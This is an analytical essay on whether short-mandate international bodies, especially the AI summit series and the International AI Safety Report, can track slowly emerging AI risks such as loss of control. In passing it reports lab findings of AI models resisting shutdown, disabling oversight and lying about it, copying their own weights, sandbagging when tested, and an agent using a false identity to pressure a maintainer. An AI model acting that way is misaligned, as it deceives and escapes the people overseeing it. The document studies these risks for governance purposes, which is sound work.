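# Can international bodies with short, renewable mandates track slowly emerging AI risks?

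## Mandates, money, staff and risks that build up slowly

Governments set up international assessment bodies to gather and report evidence on problems that cross borders. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. Similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer. A 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England led to the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a yearly review of research on the risks of advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). In its first report (2026), the panel described itself as the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI and named "lack of continuity" among the limits of other assessments, although its own members serve three-year terms.

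Most such bodies work on short terms, with borrowed staff and money that donors may withdraw. Some of the dangers they study, above all the loss of human control over AI systems, may develop over many reports and several changes of staff. It is unclear whether a body on short terms can track such a danger and warn of it in time. A permanent mandate does not obviously solve the problem, since the IPCC has no end date and still came close, in late 2026, to losing its 2027 budget.

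### Three durations

A mandate is the formal decision that creates a body and sets its tasks, powers and, often, end date. A body with an end date stops working unless its parent institution decides to renew the mandate. When people call a body temporary or permanent, they usually mean the length of its mandate, but how long its funding lasts and how long its people stay also matter, and the three can differ.

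A body with a ten-year mandate cannot promise to repeat a measurement every year for five years if it is funded by one-year grants and borrows its scientists from universities for eighteen months at a time. A panel with a one-year mandate, however, may keep the same chair and drafting team for a decade if governments renew it routinely and the team wants to stay.

Such a body relies on outside experts, often part-time and unpaid, who judge the evidence and sign the conclusions, and on a secretariat that organises their work, keeps the files and deals with governments. A standing secretariat is a permanent staff that serves the body between meetings and reports, but many young bodies have only a temporary team on loan from a ministry or an institute. The difference matters for institutional memory, the knowledge of past findings, methods and mistakes that survives a change of people. Published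 reports hold part of that knowledge, but they seldom record why an earlier team dropped an indicator or which paragraph a government disputed.

### Who pays, and for what

An assessed contribution is a payment that a state owes as a condition of membership. The UN divides the bill using a common scale based mainly on the size of each economy, so no government can lower its share on its own. A government can still pay late or pay only part, which may leave a body short of cash even though its members have approved the full budget.

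A donor may make, reduce or stop a voluntary contribution at will. If the donor attaches no conditions, the head of the body can spend the money on whatever seems most pressing. If the contribution is earmarked, the body may spend it only on what the donor names. Suppose a secretariat receives four million dollars for work on AI in hospitals and one million without conditions. Its mandate may include loss of control over AI, and its experts may think the subject urgent, but only the one million can pay for that work. Donors can therefore influence agenda-setting, the choice of which questions a body examines, without changing its mandate. Earmarking can also protect research, because a single committed donor can keep funding work that a majority of governments would have cut.

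Loans of staff and offices are voluntary contributions in kind. An international body that relies on them gets its funding and staff from the same host government, and can lose both at once if that government loses interest.

### Slowly emerging risks and loss of control

A slowly emerging risk is one whose signs accumulate over several reporting rounds, with no single event that forces attention. Antibiotic resistance is an example from medicine. Each year's figures look a little worse than the last, and the trend is visible only to someone who has counted the same thing in the same way for a long time.

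Loss of control means that people can no longer dependably steer an AI system that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. In a mild case, a system in a laboratory ignores an instruction to shut down and the researchers unplug it. The extreme case is what the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI takeover. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano means a world in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and in which an ordinary citizen or a president could no more stop them than a private person could stop the US military.

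The signs so far are relatively mild. According to the UN AI Panel, AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site, hid its actions, and used a false identity to pressure the human maintainer. Taken alone, each such episode could be reassuringly explained by an odd test, an old model, or a fault that the developer has since repaired. To judge whether the episodes form a trend, a body needs comparable observations from several years and someone who remembers the conditions of each.

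Comparable observations are becoming harder to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the testing organisation METR. The UN AI Panel calls the resulting problem an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late.

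### Is the risk slow at all?

Researchers disagree about whether AI risks build up slowly. Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Wells, Christiano opened the lectures by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Much of the risk lies later in the period, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also gives a near-term figure. The forecast carries some weight because Christiano believed for years that AI would take off relatively gradually, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction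 warning* (2026) noted in September.

Later in November Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation, when machines will be able to do all the work, is 2040. Christiano's figure is the probability of a takeover within a period, so neither estimate follows from the other. Erdil's estimates are easier to compare with those of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same interview, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that, within three years, AI systems will improve AI so fast with a fixed stock of computing power that years of progress fit into months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Patel reported that the two did not regard this as a huge difference, and that both thought a plan was needed at either probability.

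Their disagreement depends on how far AI can speed up AI research, and the best evidence on that is only partly public. METR studied the question inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An international panel without access to that evidence has to take the conclusion largely on trust.

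Others expect a longer adjustment. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that AI is best understood as a normal technology whose effects people can adapt to over time, unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. Forecasts can also change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel described shifting within a few months from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030.

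An institution could fail in different ways under the two timetables. The three years in Christiano's forecast equal one term on the UN AI Panel, three editions of a yearly report, or less than half of one IPCC assessment cycle, the period from planning a major report to publishing it. A body that spent one of those years negotiating its own renewal could miss the decisive period. The fourteen years to Erdil's median span more than four UN panel terms and about two IPCC cycles. Over that time, the greater danger is that the people who noticed the early signs will have left, taking their methods with them.

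### How quickly a report ages

A simple calculation can show how much AI capabilities could change between reports. The UN AI Panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can accomplish, measured in human effort, doubled every four to seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

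If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. An IPCC cycle lasts roughly six and a half years, or 78 months.

| Interval | Doublings, at one per 7 months | Growth | Doublings, at one per 4 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | 3 | 8-fold |
| 3 years | 5.1 | 35-fold | 9 | 512-fold |
| 6.5 years | 11.1 | about 2,300-fold | 19.5 | about 740,000-fold |

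Over a full IPCC-length cycle, a one-hour horizon would grow to a little more than one working year with the longer doubling time and to about 370 working years with the shorter one. A difference of only three months in doubling time changes the result by a factor of more than 300, which is reason enough not to use the last row as a forecast.

The rate at which AI task horizons grow also changes. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report used a doubling time of seven months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. A few months later, the UN AI Panel gave a range that went as low as four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five,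 and the forecast already looked much too low. The 12-hour estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Time horizons also need careful interpretation. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the original time-horizon study's main authors warned that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks. The note also called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because the test tasks are self-contained while long human projects need collaboration. A horizon based on 50% success is too lenient for work where errors have serious consequences. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

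The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore better suited to comparing one year with the next than to predicting a date. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend's relevance outside tests. Naam calculated that, at 80 per cent success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those Google observed. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam found the gap widening.

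None of these figures measures loss of control. Assessors watch how long a model can work without help because longer work gives its operators more to supervise, but a model that can work for longer may be more or less obedient than its predecessor. The calculation shows only how quickly a yearly report goes out of date. Even at the slowest rate in the table, by the time the next edition appears, new models can handle tasks three times as long as the models in the previous edition could. A report can also fall behind before it is published. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin pointed out that OpenAI released its o3 model, with striking advances in abstract reasoning, between the completion of the first Safety Report in December 2024 and its publication the following month.

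### What short terms might do

Critics of short terms argue that they give a chair a motive to leave contentious findings for the next edition, because the governments that receive a body's findings often decide whether it continues. The next chair will have the same motive. People who give a warning are also embarrassed during their term if it looks exaggerated, but have long since moved on if events confirm it ten years later. Turnover is a further problem, since each new team must learn what the last one knew and may change the methods, which breaks the series of observations needed to track a slow risk.

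Defenders of short terms can also point to incentives. An expert who will be back at a university next year has no post to protect and can be blunt, whereas career officials in a permanent agency have to work with the same governments and donors for decades. Regular turnover brings in people who know the current technology. A short cycle forces frequent updates, and each renewal lets governments correct a mandate that focuses on the wrong issues.

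Both accounts may be partly right, since turnover could make warnings franker and follow-up worse. But they lead to different predictions. If the critics are right, bodies on short terms should take up difficult subjects late, soften their warnings as renewal approaches, and lose track of earlier findings from one report to the next. If the defenders are right, these bodies should warn earlier and more plainly than permanent ones that face the same evidence.

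A body's closure is poor evidence for either side unless one knows the reason. Governments may choose short mandates for subjects they already distrust, and they may close a body because it warned them. In that case, the short mandate didn't stop the body from giving the warning, but it did make the body easy to close.

### The odds of renewal

The risk from frequent renewal is easy to underestimate. Suppose a body has one-year mandates and each renewal succeeds with probability 0.95. It needs nine renewals to reach the end of its tenth year, and the probability of getting all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. A body with three-year mandates needs renewals only after years three, six and nine, so its probability is 0.95³, or about 0.86.

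This assumes that every renewal has the same odds and is independent of the others, but real bodies differ. If half of them were certain of every renewal and the other half had a 0.90 chance each time, the average chance at the first vote would still be 0.95, but 69 per cent of the yearly bodies would reach the end of year ten instead of 63 per cent. The figure for the three-year group would stay at about 86 per cent. A body that had won eight votes would also be more likely than a new one to belong to the half that was certain of renewal.

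The comparison also depends on the assumption that a vote after three years is no riskier than a vote after one. But hostility among governments may build up over time, however often they vote. If the risk over three years is the same as the risk from three yearly votes, each three-year renewal succeeds with probability 0.95³, and both bodies have the same 0.63 probability of surviving. Longer terms improve survival only insofar as the vote itself creates the risk, by giving opponents a date, a forum and something to bargain over.

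The same arithmetic applies to money. A body with no end date still faces a yearly vote if its budget needs annual approval, though losing that vote may mean a year with less money rather than closure.

### Questions for every case

Nine cases provide evidence on these expectations. Five involve short mandates or rotating hosts: the AI summits, the Safety Report, the UN AI Panel, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and UN investigators whose mandates governments declined to renew. The other four are three permanent institutions (the World Health Organization, the IPCC and the International Atomic Energy Agency) and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a small board that warned of a pandemic.

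The same questions apply to each body. What did it examine, and which subjects within its mandate did it leave out? What did it keep on record so that a later report could revisit an earlier finding using the same measure, or explain why the measure had changed? What did it warn of, how long after the first evidence was available, and how long before its next renewal or budget decision? Did governments then renew it, underfund it, narrow its task or close it, and did they give a reason?

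## The AI summits: an agenda set by each year's host

The AI summits are international meetings that a different country hosts every six to twelve months. The series has no governing treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff. It also has no mandate that could expire, so it continues as long as some government offers to host the next meeting. The host chooses the guests and the topics. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observed that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities instead of a consistent theme.

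### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain named the first meeting, held in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Its subject was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named "unintended issues of control" as a possible source of substantial risk. They also resolved to build a shared understanding of these risks and sustain it "as capabilities continue to increase". This is close to the work of tracking slowly emerging risks, but they did not assign it to a particular body. They promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

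South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. The leaders' declaration was general, but ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further than Bletchley in a separate statement, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. None of the other summit declarations describes loss of control so precisely. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

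France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the programme to include jobs, energy and AI in the public interest. In the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories praised the first two summits for their work on safety and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They did not mention severe harm, human control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

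India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its government had planned to promote "AI for All", emphasising access and affordability, and the outcome closely matched that plan, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026). The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "control". In the nearest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers called for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognised a voluntary shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

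A final declaration is a narrow measure of a summit, because it contains only what every signatory would accept. People in New Delhi did discuss the risks of autonomous systems, including at an official session on monitoring AI agents that the nonprofit Partnership on AI ran and described in *Building Momentum*. But the declaration is the main thing that one host hands to the next, and if a subject drops out of it, there is no staff to bring it back. The evidence had not become more reassuring in the meantime. The UN AI Panel reported resistance to shutdown, which is the kind of behaviour the ministers in Seoul had in mind.

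### Who checked the Seoul commitments

Apart from the Safety Report, the best-known product of the summits is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the French summit, according to the text reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If no safeguard could achieve this, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

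The commitments did not name an outside inspector. Companies had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics or the public took part in judging whether they met the commitments. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British security think tank RUSI, one original aim of the summits was to give companies a place to present and improve their frameworks. On that view, the governments assembled in Paris were the natural audience for a progress report, but their joint statement does not assess which companies had met their commitments.

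Nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, used the group's tracker and counted six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. The grades and the compliance counts are consistent if a company could publish every required element and still do it badly. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds in all the companies' policies, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

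More companies signed later, and independent researchers kept counting how many had published a framework. Twelve had done so by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which found that outsiders often could not tell whether a company was following its own framework. The paper recommended that companies pay independent reviewers to check, and reported that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do so. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted twenty signatories, eight of which, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework.

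The published frameworks were also of low quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those of twelve developers and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent. That was three times the median, so the median was about 18 per cent.

The summit calendar probably did some good here. Velasco and colleagues argued that regular meetings helped turn discussion into firm commitments, because companies had a date and a public occasion to prepare for. A November 2025 update to the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that more than half of existing frameworks dated from that year. The timing fits the deadline, but lawmakers had also begun to use such frameworks in legislation, which gave companies a separate reason to write them. The calendar was much less useful for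 checking whether companies followed their frameworks, since that requires someone to return to the same documents after the summit. Partnership on AI announced after the New Delhi summit, 21 months after Seoul, that it would do part of this work by tracking past and future summit commitments.

### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

The leaders in Seoul also wanted the new government institutes that test advanced AI to work together. Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), the network's mission statement, describes the members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". The US standards agency NIST announced that, by the time they met, the members had completed a first joint testing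 exercise and agreed a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced systems.

Thirteen months later the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The regulatory news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain, which became the network's coordinator, attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" in its government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members had set out to advance safety, but their new purpose was to strengthen the science of evaluation, which the UK's AI Security Institute linked to building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI.

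Tracking a slow risk requires comparable measurements, so the new purpose could help. The network has since published a document on best practice in evaluation, but agreeing on how to run a test does not oblige any member to test for loss of control. The members' access to models is also not secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

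The renaming also complicates the case against rotating hosts. The network consists of government institutes with their own staff, and its agenda does not restart with each summit, yet it moved away from the language of safety in the same period as the summits did. A likely explanation is that several important governments had changed their priorities, in which case a permanent summit staff would have faced the same pressure.

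### A secretariat for the summits

Velasco and colleagues published their memo just before the Paris summit. They considered the first two summits successful, but warned that leaving the agenda to each host could break up work on long-term problems and let important initiatives lapse. They also noted that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in the safety of advanced AI. The group was close to the process it was judging. It included Google DeepMind staff and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report. Organisers of earlier summits had also taken part in a workshop for the memo.

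The memo compared three ways of running the series:

- **Light coordination.** The host does most of the work, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts, as in the G20, a forum of major economies. This is cheap and flexible, but records are patchy and knowledge gets lost.
- **A hybrid.** A small core team stays for several summits and works with a team that the host appoints. It needs continuing money, and in return gives the series what the memo called "modest institutional memory".
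- **A formal secretariat.** Permanent, independent staff track commitments from one summit to the next. This gives the most continuity, but governments must negotiate its funding and location, and some may distrust the organisation that houses it. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, one of the possible homes.

Velasco and colleagues recommended the hybrid. They also proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. It would bring together the countries that lead in the technology, and the main AI companies might attend as observers. Its members would form a steering committee and keep a multi-year plan. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and deal with AI in the public interest, on an agenda set by the host. Between the annual summits, smaller technical and ministerial meetings would check progress on earlier promises.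 Governments would choose each host two years ahead, so that past, present and future hosts could work together.

Under this plan, the host of the Paris summit could have added jobs and energy without displacing the risk thresholds, because the thresholds would have belonged to the Track 1 committee. It is less certain that the committee would have defended them. The memo suggested sixteen potential members, including the United States, China, India, France, Britain and the EU, and all sixteen later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Governments can accept a host's final text without having chosen its agenda, and some of the sixteen might have pressed for more in a smaller group. But a secretariat can only remind governments of what they promised, and Velasco and colleagues thought sustained political will would matter more than any institutional design.

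Eighteen months later, a July 2026 update by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the summits still relied on each host to set the agenda and on an ad hoc secretariat, which limited their long-term effect on policy. The update repeated the call for two tracks and a more durable secretariat.

### What the rotating hosts gained

Defenders of the informal series can reply that a body devoted to safety would have lost many of the governments that now attend. Velasco and colleagues partly agreed. They thought the freedom to shape a summit had helped win commitment from heads of government, and that rigid rules could weaken that commitment. The number of signatories did grow, and New Delhi was the first summit in the series with a host from the Global South.

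| Text | Countries and organisations | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 29 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 28 | yes | yes | no |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 92 | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is the best evidence for this reply. MLex called the result a diplomatic victory for India in *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The Seoul summit also supports it, because China declined to join the statement with the most specific warning about loss of control, although its representatives attended the ministerial meeting (MLex, 2024).

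The other two rows fit less well. At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a warning of catastrophic harm. In Paris, the host left such warnings out, and the United States and Britain still did not sign. Much of the growth in numbers also has a simpler explanation, since France and India invited far more countries than Britain had. They could have done so while a smaller group kept working on severe risks, as in the two-track plan. The New Delhi agreement also gave up some substance for breadth. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that the non-binding text called for equitable AI but avoided the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few economies and companies.

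### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and hosts have been announced through 2028. That gives future hosts the two years' notice that the Oxford memo recommended, although the topics still depend on each year's host.

Loss of control has returned to the diplomatic agenda through a different rotating chair, the G20 presidency, which Britain holds for one year in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Nine months earlier Britain had endorsed the New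 Delhi text, which does not contain the word "control".

A new chair can therefore quickly revive a subject that an earlier one dropped, while a permanent body with a settled programme might have taken longer. The proposal for independent checks also addresses the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. But Britain has only a year to negotiate the compact, and the disclosures will still have to be collected after 2027. Unless the members also decide who will collect them, the next presidency will choose.

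## The International AI Safety Report: a yearly report with a borrowed secretariat

Each AI summit has had a new host, but Britain has run the Safety Report since the Bletchley summit. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for the next summit. Britain kept running the report while the summits turned away from severe risks, although it had promised to do so only until somebody else could.

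### A mandate without an organisation

The report's mandate comes from 30 nations that agreed at Bletchley to develop an "international, independent, and inclusive report" on frontier AI, according to the British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Britain, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to deliver it. The agreement didn't found an organisation with members, dues and an end date, so governments don't have to vote on renewing the report, but they have no formal duty to continue it either.

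Britain and the participating countries also agreed that Britain would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed" and that Bengio would remain chair for 2025. Britain's hosting mandate therefore has no fixed end, which protects the report from suddenly losing its secretariat but gives nobody a reason to hurry to find it a permanent home.

Most of the secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute, and the rest at Mila, Bengio's AI institute in Quebec. It organises the reviews and supports the writers. The secretariat is a voluntary contribution in kind, and the government's page lists no budget for it. The other governments have a smaller role. Each nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to change.

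### The position in late 2026

Bengio remained chair after 2025. When the second report came out in February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report confirmed in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that Britain had commissioned it too and that the British institute still housed the secretariat. More than two years after Bletchley, no long-term international host had taken over.

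It is unclear whether there will be a third edition. The British government evidently expected more reports, since it has withdrawn its old page and directs readers to the report's own website for "future reports". But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly announced a third edition or said who would pay for it. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. On the same timetable, work on a third edition for the 2027 summit in Geneva would already be well advanced, so either it is going on without an announcement or the yearly schedule has slipped.

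In January 2025, the advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), counts 29 nominating countries, and those it names include China but not the United States. The report still drew on American expertise, with researchers at Stanford and MIT among its writers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI also reviewed the second. The loss is political, because the government with the most influence over the leading developers no longer has a nominee who has read and commented on the evidence.

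Other governments continued to promote the report. Australia, which had changed its panel member between editions, was still updating its public page on the second report in June 2026 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

### Loss of control in five publications

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a three-page section on loss of control, which it defines as potential future scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. The evidence it presents is mostly theoretical. In mathematical models, many idealised agents with a goal and enough planning ability hinder attempts to switch them off, because they could not reach their goal once switched off. The report notes that most of these models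 assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence the goals their systems acquire. It also cites a few cases in which AI systems learned to create false beliefs in others because this was useful.

Experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control, but they disagreed about the future. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw it as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

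Eight months later, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) changed the definition of loss of control to require that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This shifted the emphasis from whether people could restrain a system to whether they could recover after failing to. The report also distinguished active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, from the passive kind, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. It focused on the active kind, which it split into the questions of whether future systems will be able to undermine control and whether they would use that ability.

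On the first question, the International AI Safety Report listed ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and self-replication. It reported "modest" growth in such capabilities, based mainly on tests of OpenAI's o1 model. One outside evaluator had found that o1 was capable of simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading oversight. On the second question, the report described an experiment in which people with little time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations.

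The middle group of experts now saw the risk as "modest-likelihood" instead of "low-likelihood". The report also moved the possibility of human extinction into the section's opening summary. It still stated flatly that existing systems could not undermine human control.

The two Key Updates, short reports issued between the full editions, covered the subject in much less depth. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* has three paragraphs headed "Monitoring and controllability". They do not define loss of control or describe how far experts disagreed about its likelihood, although a list of key definitions at the end of the update defines control as the ability to oversee a trained system and adjust or halt it. They do report an important new finding that some models could detect that they were being tested and change their behaviour, for instance by underperforming.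 The update stressed that most of this evidence came from laboratories and that its meaning for ordinary use was uncertain.

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* covered safeguards and had no section on loss of control. Its most relevant passage was about the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Developers can check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but if they also use it to correct the model in training, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still misbehave.

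In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the definition again, to cases where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible", though the executive summary kept the older wording. They left passive loss of control to a footnote and a chapter on human autonomy. They also added a third condition to the earlier two, the setting in which people deploy a system. A misaligned customer service chatbot can do far less harm than the same model connected to a power grid and authorised to run code.

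The evidence was much stronger than in 2024. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A model in the same study copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a strange task might be a test. But the International AI Safety Report noted that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. It concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

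Bengio and colleagues described two groups of experts where the earlier reports had three. One group found loss-of-control scenarios implausible, and the other found them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because of their severity. Experts who thought loss of control was likely were no longer described as a separate group. The section also no longer included the mathematical models that had been prominent in both earlier reports.

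Over these five publications, the evidence grew, the definition tightened, and the description of expert opinion changed. The reports describe groups of experts without counting them, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" became "modest" because experts had changed their minds or because an editor preferred the word. Staff turnover does not explain that change, because everyone who wrote the interim report also worked on the next one.

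The reports have kept covering loss of control, an awkward subject that a body on short terms might be expected to drop. It has its own section in all three main reports, even though three different countries hosted the summits that received them. The contrast between report and summit text was sharpest in 2026. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "risk", but India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword to the second report in which he drew attention to "dangerous capability thresholds". A writing team that does not answer to any summit host could keep covering a subject after the diplomats had removed it from their own text.

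### Who stayed from one edition to the next

The reports list their contributors by name, so it is possible to count how many stayed.

| Group | From May 2024 to January 2025 | From January 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 of 16 | 13 of 29 |
| Senior advisers | 25 of 26 | 23 of 32 |
| Secretariat | no full list for 2024 | 5 of 10 |

Paul Christiano was the only adviser to leave in the first period, having taken a post at the US AI Safety Institute. Most of the turnover came after the first full report, when more than half of its writers and five of the eight named staff at the British institute left. Both people at Mila stayed. The second report had two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers. Only Philip Fox among these nine had written for the January 2025 edition.

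These figures overstate the loss of experience. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who had led the scientific work and the writing of the first report, stayed on as advisers while the new team planned the second, and then as consultants. Three other former writers reviewed drafts. Twelve of the first report's 29 writers do not appear in the second in any role. Of the second report's 33 writers, 13 had worked on the first and another 11 on the October update, leaving nine newcomers. This overlap suggests a managed handover, though a list of names cannot show how much each person did.

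The full reports of 2025 and 2026 also have much in common. Both cover what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, and both classify loss of control as a risk from malfunctions. In each section the writers state what has changed since the previous edition and where evidence is lacking. Some sentences are almost identical, including one that describes the "likelihood, nature, and timing" of loss of control as unusually ambiguous. The review process is also similar, with specialists, the advisory panel, companies and civil society groups commenting and the writers keeping the final say.

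Measurements carried over less well. The list of capabilities that could undermine control shrank from ten to seven. The writers replaced "scheming" with "oversight evasion" and dropped AI development, offensive hacking and general research. They still discussed hacking and AI research elsewhere, but they did not score the original ten again, so the reports don't show how each one developed over the year.

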